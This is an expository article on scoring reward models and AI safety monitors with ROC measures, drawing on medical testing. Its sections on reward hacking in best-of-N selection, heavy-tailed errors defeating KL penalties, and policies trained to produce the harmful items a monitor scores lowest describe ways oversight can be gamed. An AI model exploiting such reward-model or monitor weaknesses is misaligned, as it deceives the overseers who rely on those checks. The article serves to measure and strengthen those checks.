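The shape of Q near the top depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose correct responses have a true reward of 1, incorrect ones have 0, and both are equally common. The reward model adds a random error with probability density p, independent of correctness. A response with score s is then either correct with an error of s − 1 or incorrect with an error of s, so the odds that it is correct are p(s − 1)/p(s).

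For normally distributed errors, these odds grow without limit, because each further point of error is much less likely than the one before. For the Laplace distribution, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of its peak, an extra point of error always reduces the density by the same factor. The odds then level off. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that an error of 100 is not much rarer than an error of 99. Student's t distribution is an example, and its tail gets heavier as its "degrees of freedom" decrease. This table shows the share of responses that are correct at different scores, for errors with a scale of 1:

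| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for any bounded true reward. As the score increases, the expected true reward approaches its maximum if the errors are normal and a plateau above the policy's average if they are Laplace. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it returns to the policy's average, so if selection helps at some moderate N, there must be a best N beyond which the benefit shrinks.

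That best N can be small. Gui and colleagues calculate that, when correct and incorrect responses are equally common, the best N is 5 if the errors follow a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the scale of the errors hardly changes these values. With lighter tails, the decline may begin far beyond any practical N. In a simulation with 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at N = 512.

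Heavy-tailed errors can have this effect even when they are rare. If a reward model's errors are normal except on a small fraction η of responses, where they are heavy-tailed, that fraction supplies all the extreme scores once N is large enough. Halving η only doubles the N at which this happens. An audit of typical errors could therefore find a normal distribution and miss the heavy-tailed errors that matter at large N.

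In all these cases, the errors were independent of quality. Independent heavy-tailed errors eventually cancel the benefit of selection, but in the limit they don't make it worse than picking at random. Selection can become worse than random when the spread of the errors depends on quality, even if the errors are normally distributed. Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, best-of-N converges on responses from the quality level with the widest errors. If that level is below the policy's average, selection eventually lowers the quality of the responses.

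The scorer with b = 2, one of the three with an AUC of 0.90, has this problem. Its scores for incorrect responses are twice as spread out as those for correct ones. We measure scores from the mean of the incorrect responses, in standard deviations of the correct ones, and again assume that half of all responses are correct. At a score of 4, 89% of responses are correct. The share falls to 57% at 6, 15% at 7, and 1% at 8. The difference in means raises the log-odds that a response is correct in proportion to the score s, but the difference in spreads lowers them in proportion to s², so it outweighs the difference in means at extreme scores.

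### The contest between correct and incorrect responses

Yano and colleagues describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, a sample of N responses contains about Np correct and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. The AUC on the prompt determines whether accuracy rises or falls from N = 1 to N = 2, and the upper tails determine where it ends up. Combining the two gives four typical patterns:

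| AUC on the prompt | Responses with the dominant upper tail | Typical accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Correct | Rises toward 100% |
| Above 0.5 | Incorrect | Rises, then falls toward zero |
| Below 0.5 | Correct | Falls, then rises toward 100% |
| Below 0.5 | Incorrect | Falls toward zero |

Yano and colleagues call the pattern in the second row reward hacking. For normally distributed scores, it occurs when correct responses have a higher mean but incorrect responses have a wider spread. Even when correct responses dominate, an imperfect reward model with normally distributed scores reduces the probability of failure slowly, roughly as a power of N. The probability would shrink exponentially with a perfect selector, because one correct response in the sample is enough.

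The paper also estimates where the decline sets in. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). Setting the values for correct responses (c) and incorrect ones (w) equal gives the turnover formula:

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

The turnover happens at a larger N when the means are further apart, and at a smaller N when the standard deviations differ more. For the scorer with b = 2, the means are 2.87 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, so N* = e^4.1, or about 61.

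This value is only a rough guide, because the formula for N* ignores p and uses an approximation that is inaccurate for small samples. In simulations with normal scores, Yano and colleagues found that N* agreed well with the best N. But if we apply the quantile formula to the scorer with b = 2 and a policy that is right half the time, accuracy peaks at about 86% near N = 9. It falls to 78% by N = 61 and returns to 50% at about N = 700, so 61 would not be a safe limit even though accuracy there is still well above 50%.

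Yano and colleagues then tested the theory on real reward scores. They used 2,878 pairs of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses per pair. Six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench 2 scored the responses. To measure accuracy at each N, they drew N of the 10,000 responses and repeated this 1,000 times.

The conditions for reward hacking were common. In 71% of cases, correct responses had the higher mean score but incorrect ones had the larger variance. In summary statistics for the six reward models on three sets of responses, correct responses had the higher mean in all 18 comparisons, and incorrect ones had the larger variance in 16.

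However, actual declines did not dominate the results. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. In the cases the researchers classed as reward hacking, accuracy was 15.7% at N = 32 and 16.2% at N = 256, but fell to 4.9% at N = 8,192. The overall average did not show this drop because accuracy on other problems kept improving.

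One reason the conditions are so much more common than the declines may be that a slightly larger variance matters only at enormous N. For one reward model's scores of answers by Pythia-12B, an older language model, the variances were 2.3 for correct responses and 2.5 for incorrect ones. With these variances, the turnover formula gives an N larger than anyone could sample. Another reason is that variance measures spread in both directions. On grade-school math problems, all six reward models' scores for incorrect responses had a longer tail toward low scores than toward high ones. The low tail increases the variance but cannot help an incorrect response get the highest score. The scores were also often not normally distributed. For Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, the scores of incorrect answers by Pythia-12B passed a normality test on only 23% of problems.

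Yano and colleagues also turned their theory into a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. After at least 32 responses, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct responses. If the other distribution is wider, the rule estimates N* and stops sampling once N reaches that value. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and a budget of 8,192 responses, the rule reduced sampling by 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4%. In the reward-hacking cases, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%. That recovers only about a third of the accuracy lost since N = 32, perhaps because the rule's estimate of the upper tail comes from a curve fitted to all the scores.

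### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Here the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. If the proxy reward of the starting policy's responses is heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such policies are hardly better than the starting policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

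The proof relies on making extreme scores slightly more common. For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t², so the starting policy exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million responses. A new policy does so once in 2,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before. Its mean proxy reward rises by at least 5 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of that for best-of-10. Repeating the construction with a higher threshold gives the same gain for an even smaller divergence. The construction fails for a normal distribution, because high scores are so rare that making them common enough to raise the mean requires more and more divergence as the threshold rises.

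Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit. They get similar results when they replace the KL penalty with a rule that accepts any response above a threshold, so the failure is not specific to KL divergence. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors bring the expected true reward back to its starting value if they are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail.

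The theorem proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the KL divergence and the proxy reward would more likely grow together, which may let the true reward rise too. They see a greater risk when developers cap the divergence at a fixed value or adjust the penalty to hold it there. In that case, once the mean proxy reward is high, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

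To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, the researchers tested two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normal or otherwise light-tailed, though the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

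Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the chat model, more than best-of-60,000 sampling would produce. The policy's mean reward would rise by only about 0.03 points. This is evidence against the catastrophic case for these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both models are small and old by current standards.

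Gao and colleagues had already ruled out independent normal errors as the cause of the decline they measured in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is that errors depend on quality, so that optimizing for high scores brings out features that make responses worse. In their example, errors average zero at every level of true reward, but only responses of middling quality have any error. Those responses come to dominate the highest scores, and the expected true reward returns to the average. The same effect of unequal spread appears in the proof by Gui and colleagues. Checking that the reward model is right on average at each quality level would not detect this effect.

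Best-of-N avoids the severe form of the failure under two assumptions made in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The first is that the probability of a reward exceeding t in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and θ is 2 for tails like those of a normal distribution, 1 for exponential tails and below 1 for heavy ones. The second is that selection affects responses only through their rewards. Under these assumptions, best-of-N raises the mean proxy reward above that of the starting policy by at most an amount of order (log N)^(1/θ).

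In the quantile formula, N·u^(N−1) is never larger than N, so best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before. By contrast, in the example with scores above 10,000, the new policy made those responses 50,000 times as likely while hardly changing the KL divergence. For this reason, the researchers recommend replacing KL divergence in training with Rényi divergence, a related measure that puts more weight on large increases in probability.

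Their conditions exclude power-law tails, including Student's t distribution and the 1/t² example. The guarantee limits only the proxy reward and does not imply that the true reward improves. The reward model with exploits in 0.5% of responses could score every response between 0 and 1 and satisfy all the conditions, but best-of-1,024 would still return an exploit 99% of the time.

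## Measures from medical testing that look at one part of the ROC curve

The reward model with exploits had an AUC of 0.891, but its sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate was zero. The exploits made up 1% of the bad responses and outscored every good one, so a threshold that held the false-positive rate to 1% also rejected all the good responses. Medical researchers often judge tests by measures like this because doctors can rarely use more than a small part of a test's ROC curve.

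### Screening tests and rule-out tests

Screening for a rare disease is practical only at a very low false-positive rate. *Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125*, a study of blood markers for early ovarian cancer, bases its target rate on the number of operations per cancer found. That number should be at most ten, and the researchers aimed for five to be safe. About one apparently healthy postmenopausal woman in 2,500 develops the disease each year, so cancer must be 500 times as common among the women sent for surgery. An ultrasound scan after a positive blood test removes nine-tenths of the false positives, which provides a factor of 10, so the blood test must provide the remaining factor of 50. If the blood test detects nearly all cancers, this requires a false-positive rate of 1/50, or 2%. The researchers therefore compared the markers' sensitivities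 at 98% specificity.

A blood test without the ultrasound would have to meet even stricter requirements. According to the review *High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer*, it would need a specificity above 99.6% and a sensitivity above 75% for one positive result in ten to be an early cancer. These requirements apply only to screening. *Circulating Tumor DNA in Ovarian Cancer* (2026) notes that AUC remains informative when doctors use the same kind of test on women who already have a suspicious mass, since cancer is much more common among them.

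By contrast, a test that rules out a dangerous disease must miss almost nobody. One such test measures troponin, a protein whose level in the blood rises when the heart is damaged. Gilje, Mohammad and colleagues (2024), in *A Single High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin T Strategy for Ruling Out Myocardial Infarction*, studied 24,973 patients who came to Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Within 30 days, 1,668 of them had a heart attack or died.

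Clearing everyone with less than 5 nanograms of troponin per liter would have missed 14 of these patients, a sensitivity of just over 99%, and cleared 36% of all patients. A cut-off of 9 would have missed 63, a sensitivity of 96%, and cleared 60%. These counts give a specificity of 38% at the lower cut-off and 64% at the higher one. The researchers recommended the higher one because 99.6% of the patients it cleared had no heart attack and survived the 30 days, above the 99.5% that emergency doctors commonly accept.

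### Partial AUC by hand

The measures are easiest to define on an ROC curve with few points. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics* (Xia, Broadhurst and colleagues, 2012) gives made-up glucose readings for ten healthy and ten diseased people. Anyone whose reading is at or above the threshold tests positive. The table lists the corners of the resulting curve.

| Threshold (mmol/L) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
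|---|---|---|
| 18.48 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12.06 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 9.22 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 7.82 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 7.29 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

One healthy and one diseased person both have a reading of 7.29, so the curve slopes between the last two rows. Everyone with a lower reading is healthy. The AUC is 0.935.

We write ROC(x) for the sensitivity at false-positive rate x, and ROC⁻¹(y) for the false-positive rate at sensitivity y. The two simplest measures each read off one point:

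sensitivity at fixed specificity s = ROC(1 − s)

specificity at fixed sensitivity y = 1 − ROC⁻¹(y)

In the example, sensitivity at 80% specificity is 0.9, and specificity at 100% sensitivity is 0.7.

Partial AUC covers a range of false-positive rates instead of a single one:

pAUC(x₁, x₂) = ∫ ROC(x) dx, from x₁ to x₂

From 0 to 0.2, the area is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.14. Counting correct pairs for only the two highest-scoring healthy people gives the same result. Five diseased people outscore the healthy person at 12.06 and nine outscore the one at 7.82, which makes 14 of the 100 possible pairs.

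A perfect test would have an area of only 0.2 over this range, so researchers usually rescale the area. One way is to divide it by the width of the range, which gives the mean sensitivity there, 0.14/0.2 = 0.70. *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* does this for false-positive rates up to 0.1 and also reports sensitivity at a rate of 0.01, because laboratories can follow up only the first few candidates on a ranked list.

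The statistician Donna McClish proposed another rescaling, which also takes chance into account:

standardized pAUC = ½ · (1 + (pAUC − m)/(M − m))

Here M = x₂ − x₁ is the area for a perfect test and m = (x₂² − x₁²)/2 is the area for random guessing. In the example, M is 0.2 and m is 0.02, so the result is ½ · (1 + 0.12/0.18) = 0.83. *omicsNPC*, a method for ranking genes, uses this version so that readers can interpret the result like an ordinary AUC, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect test. But values in between no longer give the share of pairs ranked correctly.

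For the ten responses from the first section, the partial AUC over false positive rates from 0 to 0.2 is zero, because the bad response A ranks first. The standardized value is 0.44, which is worse than chance, although the full AUC is 0.76.

The corresponding measure for high sensitivities is the area to the right of the curve:

pAUC_sens(y₁, y₂) = ∫ (1 − ROC⁻¹(y)) dy, from y₁ to y₂

For sensitivities from 0.8 to 1, the area depends only on the two diseased people with the lowest readings. The one at 9.22 has a higher reading than nine healthy people. The one at 7.29 has a higher reading than seven and ties with an eighth, which counts as half. The area is therefore 16.5/100 = 0.165, and the mean specificity in this range is 0.165/0.2, or about 0.83.

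Some tests must meet a minimum at both ends. The World Health Organization requires a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 70% for community tuberculosis screening, and 80% and 97% for rapid COVID-19 antigen tests. Two-way partial AUC measures only the area under the curve that lies inside such limits. Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC*, show how to get it from the other areas:

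tpAUC = pAUC_spec + pAUC_sens − (AUC − y · s)

where y is the minimum sensitivity and s the minimum specificity. The term pAUC_spec is the partial AUC for false-positive rates from 0 to 1 − s, and pAUC_sens is the area for sensitivities from y to 1. If the curve never enters the permitted region, the measure is zero. With both minimums at 0.8, the glucose test gets 0.14 + 0.165 − (0.935 − 0.64) = 0.01, out of a possible 0.04.

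### A logarithmic false-positive axis

Partial AUC still favors the upper end of its range. Over false-positive rates from 0 to 0.1, the stretch below 0.01 supplies only a tenth of the weight. A logarithmic axis corrects this by giving each tenfold step equal weight:

log-scaled AUC = (1/ln(x₂/x₁)) · ∫ ROC(x)/x dx, from x₁ to x₂

The lower limit must be above zero, because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. The measure was already common in molecular docking, where programs predict which of many candidate molecules will bind to a protein. *Enrichment Score* (2022) explains that the logarithm gives more weight to the early part of the curve, which covers the candidates at the top of the ranking.

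Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used log-scaled AUC to compare language-model monitors that need little compute and detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They wanted to measure performance at the low false-positive rates required in production, and considered ordinary AUC unreliable for this and sensitivity at a single rate too noisy. They computed log-scaled AUC over false-positive rates from 0.001 to 0.1, which puts half of the weight on rates below 1%. A random scorer gets only about 0.02 on this measure. The three scorers with an AUC of 0.90 would get 0.34 for b = 1, 0.13 for b = 2 and 0.61 for b = 0.5.

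A later paper, *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026), uses ordinary AUC by default and log-scaled AUC over the same range for very strong classifiers. Its 95% confidence intervals for log-scaled AUC were about 0.02 wide on a test of cyberattack requests and about 0.05 on a smaller test of hidden reasoning.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports all three kinds of measure. Its probe checks for evidence of harmful intent in several places in a conversation, so that a single alarming word is not enough to trigger it. The baseline had an AUC of 97.4%, and the probe closed 31% of the gap to 100%, which implies an AUC of about 98.2%. Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 36% in relative terms, and log-scaled AUC by 17%. The researchers found that the last two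 measures moved closely together.

### Which measure suits which use

| Use | Errors that do the most damage | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for selection or training | Bad responses with the highest scores | Sensitivity at a fixed low false-positive rate; partial or log-scaled AUC over low rates |
| Monitor that raises alarms | Harmless items with high scores, which use up review time | The same |
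| Monitor used as a training penalty or first-stage filter | Harmful items with the lowest scores | Specificity at a fixed high sensitivity; partial AUC over high sensitivities |
| Filter that must also spare harmless traffic | Both kinds | Two-way partial AUC |

The medical definitions apply directly to a reward model that accepts responses scoring above a threshold. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) applies them to verifiers, which accept or reject each response. Best-of-N has no fixed threshold, but about 63% of its winners come from the top 1/N of scores when N is large. If a share q of the policy's responses are bad, a threshold that only the top 1/N exceed has a false-positive rate of at most 1/(qN). For N = 64 and a policy that is wrong half the time, this limit is about 3%, so partial AUC over false-positive rates from 0 to 3% covers the part of the curve where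 most winners lie.

The number of false alarms that reviewers can handle limits a monitor's acceptable false-positive rate. If reviewers can handle 500 false alarms a day and the system processes 100,000 harmless items a day, the rate must stay at or below 0.5%. The relevant measure is then how many harmful items the monitor catches at that rate.

A monitor used to penalize a policy during training resembles a rule-out test. Suppose its specificity is 30% at 99% sensitivity. At that threshold, 1% of harmful items and 30% of harmless ones go unflagged. The 1% of harmful items with the lowest suspicion scores therefore score below at least 70% of harmless items, and training can reward the policy for producing more of them. A high sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate or a high log-scaled AUC gives little assurance against this problem, because both measures describe the harmful items with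 the highest suspicion scores. McClish suggested reversing the roles of diseased and healthy people to apply partial AUC to high sensitivities. The same reversal works for log-scaled AUC, with the share of missed harmful items on the logarithmic axis.

Gilje and colleagues could accept a sensitivity of 96% because heart attacks were uncommon among their patients and do not adapt to the test. A policy under training adapts to the monitor, so the share of cleared items that are harmless today is a poor guide to safety after training. It is better to require a minimum sensitivity, although training may still produce harmful items unlike any in the test set.

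The same end of the curve matters for the first stage of a two-stage filter. In the arrangement that Cunningham and colleagues tested, an inexpensive detector clears the prompts that score below a threshold and a large classifier examines the rest. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the average cost is

cost = cost of stage 1 + f · cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. In other words, f is the first stage's false-positive rate, and the designer wants it as low as possible at a sensitivity near 100%. The best first stages cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in overall performance. These tests did not include attacks aimed at the detectors themselves. The researchers warn that an attacker who can reliably fool the first stage never faces the second.

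### Objections to partial measures

Partial measures use less of the data, so they often have less power to detect a difference between two tests. Parodi and colleagues' comparison of two ovarian cancer genes is an example. They add that small irregularities in a measured curve hardly bias the whole AUC but can noticeably distort a partial AUC.

Restricting the range can also increase statistical power if the curves differ mainly within that range. Carrington and colleagues describe a study that compared a computer with radiologists at telling malignant from benign breast tumors on mammograms. The whole AUCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.21), but the computer did significantly better at sensitivities above 90% (p = 0.03). The researchers had chosen that range because they assumed that finding cancers matters more than avoiding unnecessary biopsies.

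Calculating in advance whether a test set is large enough takes more work for comparing partial AUCs than for comparing whole AUCs. According to the tutorial *Ready to ROC?*, researchers must specify both the range that the partial AUC covers and the difference they expect to find. The calculation uses bootstrapping, which recomputes the measure on many random resamples of the data, and 1,000 simulations may take one to two hours. Chaibub Neto and colleagues' formula speeds up such calculations for two-way partial AUC because it avoids comparing every positive item with every negative one.

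The second objection is that the result depends on the chosen range. Before the exploits appeared, the reward model in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 30% at a 1% false-positive rate and 57% at a 5% rate. With the exploits, they fell to 0% and 53%, so someone who looked only at the 5% rate would see little wrong. The best protection is to derive the range from the intended use and fix it before seeing any results, as the ovarian cancer researchers did with their 98%. Gao did the same for agent monitors by requiring a sensitivity of at least 80% at false-positive rates of both 5% and 10%. It also helps to look at the curve itself because, as Füzéry, Levin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics*, two tests with the same partial AUC can perform differently within the range.

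Partial AUC also treats the two classes differently. Whole AUC is both the mean sensitivity and the mean specificity, but partial AUC over a false-positive range is only the mean sensitivity times the width of the range. Carrington and colleagues attribute this objection to the statistician Stephen Walter and answer it with the concordant partial AUC. For any stretch of the curve, this is half the sum of the area below the stretch and the area to its right. For the glucose test, it is ½ · (0.14 + 0.86) = 0.50 for the stretch up to a false-positive rate of 0.2 and 0.435 for the rest, which add up to the whole AUC of 0.935.

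This symmetry is a drawback for finding high-confidence errors. Most of the 0.50 comes from the 0.86, which compares diseased people with all ten healthy people, including those with very low glucose, so easy pairs regain much of their influence. Selection with a reward model is an asymmetric task, so ordinary partial AUC suits it better.

Finally, comparing two ROC curves at a single false-positive rate can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them over a range, even on the same data. Carrington and colleagues describe McClish's comparison of one person's readings of computed tomography (CT) scans with and without the patient's clinical history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at a false-positive rate of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. McClish gave no clinical interpretation.

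The two results are compatible. All ROC curves start at the bottom-left corner, so two of them may lie close together at first and separate only near 10%. Averaging over the range then makes the difference look smaller than it is at 10%. The single point is the relevant result for a reader who will work at 10%, while the average is more relevant if the threshold is still undecided. Chance also affects single points more. In the glucose example, sensitivity at 100% specificity is 0.5 because of one healthy person with a reading of 12.06. If that reading had been 9.0, the sensitivity would have been 0.9, while the AUC would have risen only from 0.935 to 0.975.

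### Net benefit and the choice of threshold

A fixed rate such as 1% or 99% should reflect the costs of errors, and net benefit includes those costs explicitly. Let π be the share of items that are positive and w the cost of one false positive relative to the value of catching one positive. Then

net benefit = π · sensitivity − w · (1 − π) · false-positive rate

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends reporting a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, alongside AUC. It also recommends decision curves, which plot net benefit over a range of values of w.

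Lowering the threshold raises both rates. It is worthwhile as long as the gain from extra positives exceeds the cost of extra false positives, so the best threshold is where the two balance:

slope of the ROC curve = w · (1 − π)/π

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) derives the same condition from the costs of the two errors. It also shows that the slope equals the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of a given score among positives divided by its frequency among negatives.

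As an example, suppose one item in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor is the scorer with an AUC of 0.90 and equal spreads. The best threshold then depends on how many false alarms are as costly as one missed harmful item:

| False alarms as costly as one miss | Slope at the best threshold | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.5% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 18% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 64% | 98.5% |

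Changing only the costs moves the best operating point from one end of the curve to the other. In the first row, 100,000 items would include 100 harmful ones. The monitor would catch 36 of them and raise about 1,480 false alarms, which count as much as 15 misses, so the net gain would be equivalent to catching 21 harmful items with no false alarms. At the same costs, the scorer with b = 0.5 would have a net gain of 51. With b = 2, the slope of the curve never reaches 10, so using the monitor at any threshold would be worse than not using it.

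Many researchers choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. On a smooth curve, the slope at this threshold is 1, so the choice would be right only for the middle row. Füzéry and colleagues note that the index ignores both disease prevalence and the costs of misdiagnosis, and that these costs are hard to quantify and rarely enter ROC analyses. A decision curve reduces this difficulty because one scorer may have the higher net benefit at every plausible value of w.

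Net benefit also assumes that future items resemble the test items. In the middle row, the monitor misses 18% of harmful items. If training taught the policy to write only harmful items like those, sensitivity at that threshold would fall to zero.

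## How rarity and shifting cases change what a score means

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are measured on items whose class is already known. A reviewer who receives a flag doesn't yet know whether the item is harmful, so the relevant metric is precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Precision depends on how common harmful items are.

### Bayes' rule for flags

Suppose one item in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor has a sensitivity of 90%. A million items then include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 90 of them. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate among the other 999,900 items:

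| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results for any prevalence π:

precision = π · sensitivity / (π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · false-positive rate)

Dividing correct flags by false alarms gives a simpler version:

correct flags / false alarms = π/(1 − π) · sensitivity/false-positive rate

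Medical researchers call the last fraction the positive likelihood ratio. For half of all flags to be correct, the right-hand side must equal 1, so the false-positive rate must be 0.9/9,999, or about one harmless item in 11,000. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since at a 1% false-positive rate, raising it from 90% to 100% would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring prevalence when interpreting a positive result. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

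Axelsson then imagines a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. The prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusive record, the false-positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson expects that a security officer facing mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate.

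The same arithmetic applies when doctors move a test from the clinic to the general population. *The sensitivity and specificity of tests* describes an exercise test for heart disease with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. In one group of patients, 86% of positive results are correct, which implies that about half of the group has the disease. In a community sample where 10% have it, only 38% of positive results are correct.

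Recent evaluations of AI monitors report similar drops. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read an agent's record of tool calls for signs that an attacker has redirected it. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

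*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests AI tools for checking citations, estimates that only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct if 2% of citations were bad. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical action before it happens. It requires a monitor to reach at least 70% precision at a prevalence of 8% and to miss at most a quarter of the unethical cases. A monitor that misses exactly a quarter needs a false-positive rate below 2.8% to reach that precision. None of the models tested met both requirements.

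A monitor with low precision can still be useful if a second check follows. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor in the table raises the share of harmful items from 0.01% of all traffic to 0.9% of flagged traffic. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, 45% of the items that both flag are harmful, and these include 81% of all harmful items. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because both may well flag the same harmless items.

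Rarity also makes prevalence itself hard to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that for rare violations, the false-positive rate matters more than sensitivity. In the example, the monitor flags 1.009% of items, about a hundred times the true prevalence. A standard correction recovers the true figure:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

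But if the operator believes the false-positive rate is 0.95% when it is really 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.066%, more than six times too high. The same paper notes that most false positives in its own data were borderline cases close to the written policy rather than innocent content, so a false alarm there was less wasteful than the term suggests.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) at every threshold. Average precision summarizes the curve in one number. It is the mean of the precision values calculated at each positive item, going down the ranking. Of the ten responses in the first section, the good ones are in positions 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, so the average precision is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5 + 5/7)/5 = 0.69.

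Many researchers recommend average precision over AUC when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They show that the two measures average the same errors with different weights:

AUC = 1 − mean of (false-positive rate)

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) · mean of (false-positive rate / share of all items flagged)

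Both means are taken over thresholds set at the scores of the positive items. Few items score above a high threshold, so dividing by the share of items flagged gives more weight to high-scoring false positives.

The ten responses contain two adjacent pairs in the wrong order, A above B and F above G. Swapping either pair raises the AUC by 0.04. Swapping A and B raises average precision by 0.10, but swapping F and G raises it by only 0.02. McDermott and colleagues prove that for any two such adjacent mistakes, correcting either one improves AUC equally, but correcting the higher-scoring one improves average precision more.

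They conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on how the scores are used, not on how rare positives are. Average precision gives the least weight to errors at low scores, so by this argument it suits reward models and alarms but not a filter that must catch nearly every harmful item, however rare harm is. Carrington and colleagues raise a related objection about medical screening, where doctors also need to know how reliable a negative result is. One can calculate average precision again with the classes reversed, but that gives two numbers instead of one.

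Average precision can also hide poor performance on rare kinds of positives. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly picked the change to the ranking that most improved average precision. The group with more positives benefited most, and in the more realistic version of the simulation, the other group's AUC fell. A developer who selects a monitor by average precision could similarly improve detection of a common kind of harm while worsening detection of a rare, more serious one.

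The most common objection to average precision is that it changes with the prevalence of positives in the test set. Suppose we take the ten responses and add nine near-copies of each bad one, with almost identical scores. The AUC stays at 0.76, but average precision falls from 0.69 to 0.19, although the reward model has not changed. Random scores give an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so 0.19 is good if 2% of items are positive and poor if half are. Average precision values are therefore not comparable between test sets with different prevalences.

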